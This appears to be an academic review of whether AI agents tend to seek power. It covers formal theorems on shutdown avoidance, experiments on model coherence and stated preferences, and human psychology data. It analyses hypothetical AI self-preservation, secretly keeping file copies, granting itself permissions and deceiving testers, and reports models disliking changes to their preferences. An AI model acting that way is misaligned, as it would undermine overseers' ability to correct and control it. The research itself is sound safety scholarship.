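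*f*(A | *θ*) is the probability that the procedure's outcome falls in the set A when its settings are *θ*. The procedure favours A over B when *f*(A | *θ*) > *f*(B | *θ*). Suppose that for every such *θ*, there are *n* different ways of rearranging *θ* that make the procedure favour B instead, and that no two of these rearrangements give the same setting, even from different starting settings. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A.

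In the hub example, A is shutdown and B is the three outcomes beyond the hub. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the 4 in 6 of them. In each of those 6, shutdown's value can be swapped with that of any of the three outcomes beyond the hub, and each swap gives a different arrangement in which the agent favours the hub. The agent therefore favours the hub in 18 arrangements, three times as many as those in which it favours shutdown.

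The result covers a wide range of procedures, including ones that make random errors. The agent that tosses a coin 40 per cent of the time still favours the hub in 18 of the 24 arrangements. So does an agent that tosses a coin 99.9 per cent of the time, though it takes the hub only about 50.03 per cent of the time. The theorem counts the arrangements in which an agent favours having more options, but does not measure how strongly the agent favours them. It therefore shows that power-seeking tendencies don't require perfect rationality, but a laboratory can't use it to judge whether the tendency in a given system is large enough to matter.

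The theorem's condition depends on how far ahead the agent can see. If it cannot see past the hub, only the values it gives to shutdown and to the hub affect its first step. There is only one way to swap those two values, so *n* is 1 and the theorem guarantees no more than an even split.

### When the usefulness of power predicts behaviour

Turner's model assumes a particular kind of world and a particular kind of goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees instead, in which an agent makes a series of choices, chance events intervene, and the process ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical of the argument that exploitation would force agents to do so. He assumes almost nothing about what the agent wants, only that its values come from a random process that favours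 no outcome in advance, rules nothing out, and almost never makes every outcome equally good.

On this account, an agent in a given position is more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Suppose one action allows every lottery that a second action allows, plus some new ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely than not to take the first action, with ties settled by a coin toss. If the first action widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to do so. Money or computing power might widen an agent's range in this way.

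On this account, staying in existence usually gives an agent more power, because a surviving agent can usually get the same result as if it no longer existed by doing nothing, and it has other options too. The same goes for free information, since an agent can always ignore it. These proofs are short, and some philosophers think this definition of power favours the conclusion so heavily that the result is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that an idealised result can still be a useful approximation.

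His negative result matters more for near-human systems. Most real choices close some options and open others, and he proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. An example with four possible outcomes and two kinds of power shows why. An agent with the power to exclude can rule out one outcome, which makes the other three equally likely. An agent with the power to promote can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

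| | Power to exclude | Power to promote |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent satisfied by every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent satisfied by only one outcome wants a better chance of reaching it. We can't say which kind of power an agent will seek until we know which kind of agent it is.

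The difficulty mostly goes away when an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position to that one, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So the claim that agents pursue power by default does help predict the behaviour of a system with a good chance of near-total control, provided that it can try for that control without sacrificing too much and that its prospects are not already excellent. In a world of many competing agents, much like the present one, Tarsney says that pursuing power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want. The usefulness of power may then, in his view, be of relatively little help in predicting what an agent will do.

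Systems of limited capability are much closer to the second situation, but supervision and rivals discourage large seizures of power more than small ones. If a system can keep a spare copy of its files and no one would object or notice, the copy adds options without removing any. Tarsney's positive results apply to choices like that at any level of ability, as long as the system sees the option and chooses based on outcomes.

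He also notes that one agent can have more power without others having less. If friends are ordering pizza and each would happily go along with any suggestion, each can get whatever topping they ask for. Power comes at other people's expense when agents want different things and won't defer. So whether an AI's pursuit of power would disempower people depends partly on how its aims relate to theirs.

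### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher Thorstad asks whether such theorems support the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power helps agents with many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would be a catastrophe for humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third and strongest claim. Thorstad uses himself as an example of the difference. He finds money useful for many purposes and is glad to earn some, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

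In his 2024 paper, Thorstad discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares as well as Turner's. In that model, an agent divides resources among regions of the universe, and will strip a region whose condition it doesn't care about if it can use the resources better elsewhere. Thorstad objects that this result is about trade-offs between values, and that Turner's results are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Showing that agents would disempower humanity takes a further argument. In the later paper, Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that agents may tend to preserve their options but thinks that disempowering people might close options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

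This objection succeeds against the claim that the theorems alone prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. It is much less reassuring to a laboratory that wants to rely on a near-human system, because Thorstad allows that agents may pursue some power, and the laboratory has to worry about even small amounts.

He also argues that a trick could remove the threat. In his Dreamland problem, the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep forever. If the hub in the earlier example still leads to three outcomes and Dreamland contains ten, an agent with random values picks Dreamland 10/13 of the time, about 77 per cent. If most agents really would choose Dreamland, the threat is easy to fix. If instead a sensible agent would value the ten dreams similarly because they are much alike, it is a mistake to count states as if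 the agent's values for them were independent, and the original conclusion about shutdown loses its support.

Defenders can accept that agents would treat the dreams alike. Most goals about the outside world give an agent no reason to prefer one dream to another, but they do give it a reason to care whether malaria has a cure. Staying active therefore leaves open more outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about than shutdown does. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what AI systems will care about, and Thorstad's point is that the conclusion needs such assumptions.

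His deepest objection is to the shuffling of values. Suppose a man prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her. There are many other ways he could harm her, so most shuffles of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he was ever likely to become one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Developers don't assign an AI's values at random either. Suppose training makes 90 per cent of systems value shutdown above everything else when their operators request it, while the other 10 per cent get random values. In the hub example, the share of optimal agents that avoid shutdown then falls from 75 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

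The best answer comes from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), in which Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider all the goals that would have earned the same rewards in training. These goals match on the states the agent met in training but may differ on states it has never met. Krakovna and Kramár prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that ends up with one of these goals at random is likely to avoid shutdown when it must choose between shutdown and a range of new states. The designers' choices do count in this model, because training fixes part of the goal and only the rest is random.

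This answers much, but not all, of Thorstad's objection. Neural networks value new situations by extending what they learned from similar ones, not at random, so a system that accepted shutdown in a thousand different settings will probably accept it in many more. The theorem is most relevant when a new situation differs from anything in training in a way that matters to the system. Soares worried about this kind of transition, although the theorem gives no estimate of how likely it is.

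In 2024 Thorstad also objected that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too crude to understand the reasons against doing so. The later paper supports this with a small test. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave moral reasons. Thorstad contrasts this with a simple game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests.

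The test shows that a language model can understand an instruction better than a crude reward function would capture it, which weakens the old stories about machines that take orders too literally. It is poor evidence of what a system would do during a long task when a harmful shortcut would raise its score, because GPT-4o was describing how it would behave and had no incentive to answer differently.

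### How a near-human system compares with the assumptions

The theorems rest on different assumptions, and a system at or moderately above human level meets some of them much better than others.

- It looks several steps ahead. Largely met within tasks, and much less clearly beyond them.
- Its preferences are free of cycles and stable over time. Met in part. Researchers have begun to measure how consistent models are, and the coherence theorems do not predict what they will find.
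- Its preferences are complete. Probably not met. People have gaps in their preferences, and an agent with gaps can avoid exploitation by remembering what it has turned down.
- It chooses optimally. Not met, but the result of Turner and Tadepalli doesn't require it. Errors make the tendency weaker without reversing it.
- It can be retargeted. Met in part. Developers can point the same model at very different goals, though some goals are much easier to train than others, and the theorem treats rearranged goals as equal in number, not in likelihood.
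- It cares only about outcomes. Met in part at most. Developers also train models to refuse certain actions, and a strong enough aversion to taking power can outweigh its usefulness.
- Its goals are as good as random. Not met. Human writing and deliberate training both shape them. The assumption is more plausible for the parts of a goal that training never tested.
- One option gives it more power at no cost. Met in some small matters, and rarely in large ones.
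- It has a good chance of nearly absolute power. Not met, by the definition of the limited-capability regime. This is the condition under which Tarsney's argument predicts most, so his analysis gives a laboratory little basis for forecasting how a near-human system will behave and more reason to worry about a much stronger successor.

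## Whether AI models act more consistently as they become more capable

The classic argument depends on an agent pursuing one goal consistently, and no theorem establishes whether a trained model will become such an agent. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to find out by measuring how much a model's mistakes vary between attempts, whether its stated preferences fit a single ranking, whether its probability judgements agree with one another, and whether its actions lead towards a goal. A model can improve on one measure while staying the same or getting worse on another.

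### Splitting a model's error in two

Sohl-Dickstein's essay of 2023 proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, but his evidence was a survey of impressions. Hägele and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, tested the idea on AI models in the summer of 2025, in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They gave a model the same task many times and compared its answers with the right one. Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from their own average. The squared error is the sum of the two parts, and error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

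error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model answers four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a model improved from the top row to the bottom row, its error would fall to a ninth of what it was, and its error-incoherence would rise from the minimum to the maximum. A model can therefore become far better at its task while its errors become more incoherent.

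For a whole test, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors, so questions with large errors count more. If the top and bottom rows were two questions on one test, the result would be 1/10.

Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so the researchers work with the probabilities a model gives to each option. They tried several formulas and report similar results from all. One formula squares the differences in probability, and under it a model's error-incoherence on a question can rise as the model gets that question right more often. Suppose a model picks the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always picks the same wrong one. Its error is 2(1 − *p*) and its variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. If the model goes from 50 to 90 per cent correct on that question, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Over a whole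 test the measure can still fall as a model improves, because questions it always gets right add nothing to the total error or the total variance, and the remaining errors may be on questions it always gets wrong.

### What the hot mess experiments found

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open family with up to 32 billion parameters. They answered questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also tried to fix bugs in real software on the SWE-bench benchmark, and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as their attitude to being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they took three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples. On SWE-bench, they recorded which checks each fix passed. Errors show bias if a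 model fails the same check every time, and mostly variance if the failed check changes.

The clearest result was that, in every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about disconnection, it responded differently nearly every time.

Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts longer than the median were more incoherent than the shorter ones but about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget through the provider's settings slightly reduced incoherence, except in Sonnet 4, so length itself may not be the cause. A model that has lost track of the problem may both reason for longer and reach a less predictable answer.

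The finding about length tells us something about how these models fail, although one reader objected that it is trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and nobody expects deliberate misbehaviour to grow with difficulty. Difficulty can also make mistakes more consistent, as when everybody gives the same wrong answer to a trick question. In the simple case of one tempting wrong answer, a lower success rate would reduce error-incoherence.

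The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models did better in every group. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions. For example, if bias² and variance both start at 4, and a larger model cuts them to 2 and 3, the error falls from 8 to 5 while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

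Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Each model read its position as a string of digits, wrote out the next step, and then continued by following its own steps. As the models got larger, they got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow a long path towards it.

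Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. If bias² is 1 and variance is 4, for instance, averaging 16 answers cuts the variance to 0.25 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.2. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't do this. An agent that has deleted a folder can't average that with other attempts in which it kept the folder. Still, they expect other ways of correcting errors to work similarly, and an agent that checks its work before acting could use some of them. Scattered errors may therefore be easier to remove than consistent ones.

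In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues say their results are evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the hot mess result

The most detailed published criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects to measuring incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model hardly ever fails, yet it counts as almost perfectly incoherent, and its high score is no reason to think it harmless. One of the researchers who proposed the measure replied that such a model would still be much less worrying than one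 with the two values swapped, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time.

The reply is reasonable for unintended goals that cause errors, but power-seeking may not cause errors. An agent that gave itself extra permissions while earning a perfect SWE-bench score would have an error of zero. The measure would also miss a model that behaved well only while it thought someone was testing it. The researcher answered that a deceptive model would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about something people did not want, but this is true only if the test detects that behavior.

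The critic also argued that the paper's abstract emphasised the wrong results about size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The researchers accepted part of this criticism and revised their blog post. They now call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe their finding about length as the most robust. The abstract published with the ICLR machine-learning conference used the word "incoherence", which Hägele and colleagues later changed to "error-incoherence" to avoid suggesting a muddled mind.

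The critic's objection to the toy optimiser also seems right. A small model misses the lowest point because it lacks skill, not because it is aiming at another point. The fall in bias therefore shows that larger models are more skilful, but gives little evidence about which goals an advanced system would acquire. The training data contained only one correct objective, so the models had no rival objective to learn.

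Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves from one state to the next as it writes, and only a tiny fraction of all systems that do this optimise a fixed quantity. The critic replied that only a tiny fraction write grammatical English, yet training produces systems that do. The researcher agreed that developers have to work for nearly every useful property. The argument therefore shows that coherent optimisation is unlikely to appear by accident, but it offers little reassurance because companies are working to build agents that finish long jobs.

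The most important limit, which the researchers state themselves, is that greater capability does not narrow the gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They count this gap as one part of bias. The other part is the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and greater capability should shrink both that gap and the variance. Suppose people want the answer 0 but the training objective rewards 2. A weak model's answers might average 3 with a variance of 9, giving an error of 18 and an error-incoherence of 0.5. A much stronger model's answers might average exactly 2 with a variance of 0.04, giving an error of 4.04, of which 99 per cent is bias.

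Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious fault of this kind, since science questions have right answers. Many real jobs don't, and if developers reward people's approval instead, a more capable model may only become more consistent at winning approval. The researchers conclude that their results make it relatively more important to study faulty rewards and how models exploit them. The experiments give a laboratory deciding whether to trust a near-human system some reassurance about goals that arise spontaneously, but none about goals that training encourages.

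### Preferences that fit a single ranking

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Utility Engineering* that coherence grows with scale. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and to reply with only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used a program to pick the most informative ones. They asked about each selected pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

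They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has a utility that varies around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of numbers predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting it, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

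The fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by MMLU scores. Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices between each pair would produce them in a quarter of triples. The value larger models put on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected-utility theory requires.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which a starting state leads to better or worse endings with given probabilities. Larger models' values for the starting states came closer to what the values and probabilities of the endings implied. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones. Separately, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from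 a burning museum. The largest models chose the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without coercion, and this preference did not change with model size. Larger models opposed coercive power more strongly, although some capable models still favoured it. Larger models also disliked outcomes in which their own preferences were later reversed. This stated preference resembles the wish to keep a goal unchanged that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the researchers note that it does not show models actively resisting such changes.

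Critics doubted that the numbers reflected a stable value system. The paper reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When one reader re-ran the experiment on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with wording that made clear that the people in the rejected option would die, the preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The reader also found that GPT-4o-mini sometimes preferred receiving $30 to saving a person's life, but almost always chose the life when the options were reversed. A member of the original team could not reproduce the choice of $30, and said that some models express indifference by choosing according to the order of the options. He also reported that preferences stayed stable through long programming sessions. The dispute casts more doubt on the exchange rates than on the rankings, since someone who reliably prefers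 tea to coffee may still give very different answers about how many cups of one are worth a cup of the other.

A more serious doubt is whether the preferences affect what a model does. Other researchers later repeated the choice experiment on seven models and then gave them writing tasks, such as persuasive essays and translations. They told a model that if its work won a competition, an outcome it had ranked highly would follow. The work was no better than when they promised an outcome the model had ranked low. The models could have done better, since they improved when told to try harder. Promising a harmful outcome made the work slightly worse. The models may not have believed the promises, though their written reasoning seldom suggested this. These results suggest that a model can rank outcomes consistently and still have little motive to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

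One of the paper's results also suggests a kind of inconsistency that its other tests would not detect. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On one such curve, a sum *A* due in *t* months is worth *A*/(1 + *t*). An agent with these values prefers $1,000 today to $1,500 next month, because the later sum is worth only $750 to it today. But if the choice is between $1,000 in twelve months and $1,500 in thirteen, it prefers to wait for the larger sum. A year later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. Its choices on any one day fit a perfectly consistent ranking, but it can't be relied on to carry out its own plan.

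Trades can extract value from language models whose choices break the rules of rational choice, as a money pump does in theory. The economist Isaiah Andrews has studied such trades, and Andrews (2026) finds that these violations can matter and that researchers can intervene to reduce them.

### How both results can be true

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues ask a model for a one-letter answer many times and average the results. Averaging removes variance, so this method necessarily picks out whatever is stable in the model's choices and treats the rest as noise. In the hot mess experiments, Hägele and colleagues ask for long pieces of work and report the variation between attempts as their result.

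A chess player shows how the two measures fit together. She always prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing. These preferences contain no cycles, so she is perfectly coherent by Mazeika's measure. She still loses games through different blunders. With practice she stops falling into the same opening traps, which were her systematic mistakes, and most of her remaining losses come from lapses in long endgames. By Hägele's measure she becomes less coherent as she improves, because a smaller share of her mistakes is systematic.

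Both findings bear on the step in the classic argument that requires consistency. Larger models do seem to rank outcomes more consistently, which gives some support to the people who expected coherence to grow. But ranking outcomes in a questionnaire is easier than acting on that ranking throughout a long task, which a dangerous agent would also have to do. In 2025, models' errors were most erratic on long tasks. These errors may become rarer as developers train models for longer work. If they do, the models' stable preferences, and any faults in them, will matter more.

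### Consistency in the models of late 2026

The hot mess experiments used models that are now several generations old. A study of October 2026 tests newer ones for a different kind of consistency. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for probabilities that ought to agree with one another. Suppose a model reads a news source's record and puts the chance that the source is careful at 60 per cent. It thinks a certain claim is 90 per cent likely to be true if the source is careful and 40 per cent if it is careless. It should then give the claim a probability of

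0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

If the model answers 0.80 when asked about the claim directly, its beliefs conflict. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust its answers to match earlier ones.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to agreement, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, had the largest gap. Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, which separated noise from persistent conflicts. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging would remove much of it, while Gemini's included conflicts that remained across wordings. The persistent conflicts usually differed between questions and did not lean in one direction.

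Reasoning length did not predict agreement. The two best models used 400 to 500 units of text per answer, and three less consistent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. This suggests that the finding by Hägele and colleagues about length may not extend to every kind of consistency. It doesn't contradict their result, because they measured the spread of wrong answers on much harder work. The comparison covered only 95 items, and the models ran at different reasoning settings.

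The better models' consistency is weak evidence about their goals. Potash designed the test with LawZero's Scientist AI in mind, a proposed safe system that would only estimate probabilities and never act. Coherent beliefs would make such a system more useful. They would also help an agent that already wanted power plan how to get it, but they would not make an agent want power.

### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

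Researchers have also tried to measure goal-directedness itself. An agent that falls short of the best possible actions may lack the ability rather than the aim, so in 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues first measured an agent's abilities on the parts of a task. For example, a model that succeeds at each of three steps 90 per cent of the time should complete all three about 73 per cent of the time. If it completes them only 40 per cent of the time, it isn't fully using its abilities. They found that goal-directedness in this sense was distinct from performance and carried over between tasks.

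In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it found its way through mazes on a square grid. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to the maze's orientation. From its internal activity, the researchers could recover a rough map of the maze and some of the steps it planned to take. The model's moves broadly fitted that map, even when the map was wrong in places.

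The researchers then put a key in some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the agent no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues think this suggests that objects resembling goals can distract the agent.

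The result also bears on the classic argument for instrumental convergence, on which an agent would pick up a key because the key helps. This agent sometimes picked up a key that didn't help, presumably because keys are usually worth having in games and stories. If a similar habit extended to passwords or permissions, a model could collect power without planning to use it. That would be a large extrapolation from one small model in a maze, and the experiment is better evidence that the habit exists than that it would be dangerous.

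Decisions under uncertainty offer another test of consistency. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decisions, then work out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for those decisions to make sense. If a model treats a patient for a disease to which it assigns a 10 per cent probability, it is acting as though leaving a sick patient untreated is at least nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. If it then decides not to treat a similar patient at 30 per cent, no single weighting of the two mistakes can explain both decisions, so the model was not pursuing one goal consistently.

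Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on the observer's model of the agent. They criticize a definition under which a mouse has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. If every path in the maze leads to the same place, wandering at random works as well as searching for the cheese, and the definition doesn't distinguish the two.

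Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring ability separately, as Everitt's group does, could deal with some of these cases. They think describing the goal is a harder problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It would move the same way in all three cases until someone swapped the cheese for bread. With two mice, each guessing what the other will do, the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. Looking inside the mouse's brain would not identify the goal either, because a researcher must first decide which patterns of activity count as having a goal.

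The objection is strongest in the cases that matter most for safety. An agent that wants to finish its work honestly and an agent that wants its overseers to think it has done so may act identically in every test the overseers can check. If the tests never separate the two, no measure of goal-directedness will show which goal a model has. Krakovna and Kramár's theorem about shutdown concerns sets of goals like these.

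But a laboratory can sometimes test an agent without knowing what the agent really wants. It can predict that the agent will ignore access it has no use for, leave some of that access unguarded, and count how often the agent takes it. Observers can make this count even if they disagree about what "goal" means.

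## What people show about intelligence and the pursuit of power

People are the best-studied example of human-level general intelligence, and both sides of the dispute use them as evidence. Yudkowsky suspected that the quirks that make people poor examples of consequentialism begin to fade among the most able. Ngo traced much of the human desire for power to evolution. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he said he expected that people could fairly safely ask questions of a human-level intelligence that had not evolved to do anything like taking over the world. Psychologists and economists have measured whether more intelligent people want more power, whether they get more of it, and whether they make more consistent choices.

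### Wanting power

Psychologists call three unpleasant traits the "dark triad". Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate others with few moral scruples, narcissism is a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate, and psychopathy combines a lack of remorse with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Some researchers expected clever people to show more of these traits because they could get away with more. Others expected them to show less, reasoning that people manipulate others when they lack the ability to succeed by respectable means.

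*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 people, leaving out prisoners and psychiatric patients. It measured how intelligence correlates with the Dark Triad traits, which are Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. A correlation is 0 when two things have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The average correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, and none differed significantly from zero. For Machiavellianism, the correlation was 0.079 among students and −0.043 among other adults.

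*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies and again found no correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism or narcissism. Psychopathy had a very small negative correlation with intelligence, which came from the impulsive and criminal side of the trait, while the manipulative and grandiose side was unrelated to intelligence. In a separate sample of 701 people, Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological tests online, found that intelligence had a correlation of −0.02 with Machiavellianism and −0.20 with narcissism.

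However, the dark triad describes how people treat others more than how much power they want. An ambitious politician may be scrupulous, for example, and so score low on it. Dominance, roughly a liking for taking charge and influencing others, is closer to a desire for power. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combined 159 samples that measured dominance.

| Trait | Samples | People | Correlation with intelligence | Confidence interval |
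|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (Michels) | 15 | 1,901 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Narcissism (Michels) | 13 | 2,634 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Psychopathy (Michels) | 152 | 34,253 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Dominance (Stanek and Ones) | 159 | 418,630 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Achievement (Stanek and Ones) | 132 | 69,656 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 |

Stanek and Ones report 90 per cent intervals and apply a statistical correction that raises their correlations slightly. About 85 per cent of the people in the dominance row came from one survey, Project Talent. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* reports a correlation of 0.10 without that survey, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.12.

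More intelligent people seem to be slightly more dominant. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that about 53 or 54 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence are also above average in dominance, compared with 50 if there were no link. But dominance is an imperfect measure of wanting power, because people take charge for different reasons. *Motivation to lead*, by Badura, Grijalva and colleagues, distinguishes people who see themselves as leaders from people who lead out of duty, and only the first motive looks much like a desire for power.

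Most of these studies of Machiavellianism and dominance rely on self-reports. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that people may distort their answers to look good. If more intelligent people are better at this, the true correlations with intelligence could be somewhat higher.

Taken at face value, the results modestly support Grace and others who doubt that greater intelligence has to bring single-minded pursuit of goals. The support is only modest because a correlation measures differences between people and cannot detect a motive they all share. Nearly every adult knows that money is useful, and even Omohundro's young nephew could follow the argument about shutdown. If a child can see that power is useful, extra intelligence might not increase an adult's desire for it. The correlation would then be near zero even if intelligence had given everybody some reason to seek power. The data are evidence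 against the idea that desire for power rises steeply with intelligence within the human range, but they do not test instrumental convergence itself.

### Getting power

The link between intelligence and leadership is stronger. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. On the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.27 means that about 59 of every 100 people with above-average intelligence would be above average in leadership.

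Some of the correlation between intelligence and leadership may be an illusion. It was higher when other people judged someone's intelligence than when a written test measured it, perhaps because people who already lead look clever. But it was equally strong whether leadership was measured objectively or by other people's impressions, so the link is probably not due only to reputation.

An intelligence test measures something close to what Ngo meant by understanding, and leading a group requires some of what he meant by agency. If these were nearly the same ability, we might expect a much higher correlation. For comparison, O'Boyle and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.82 between intelligence tests and the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, since becoming a leader also depends on luck, seniority and whether a post is vacant. I think the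 result gives Ngo moderate support, because understanding and the ability to gain influence are related in people, but a person can have much more of one than the other. It also gives Yudkowsky some support, because general reasoning ability helps people gain influence when they try.

The benefit of intelligence to leaders may not keep growing. Fradera (2017) describes a study in which John Antonakis and colleagues tested 379 mid-level leaders, with an average IQ of 111, from 30 mainly European countries. The study found evidence that too much intelligence can make a leader less effective. This is reassuring about a machine that has to win over human followers, but less so about one that can do the followers' work itself.

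People who are willing to manipulate others don't seem to have a special talent for it either. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of research on empathy, found a correlation of −0.089 between Machiavellianism and the ability to understand what others think and feel (95 per cent interval −0.145 to −0.032, from ten studies). People who want to control others are, if anything, slightly worse at reading them, which is one of the most useful skills for controlling them. This also fits Ngo's view, although the effect is small.

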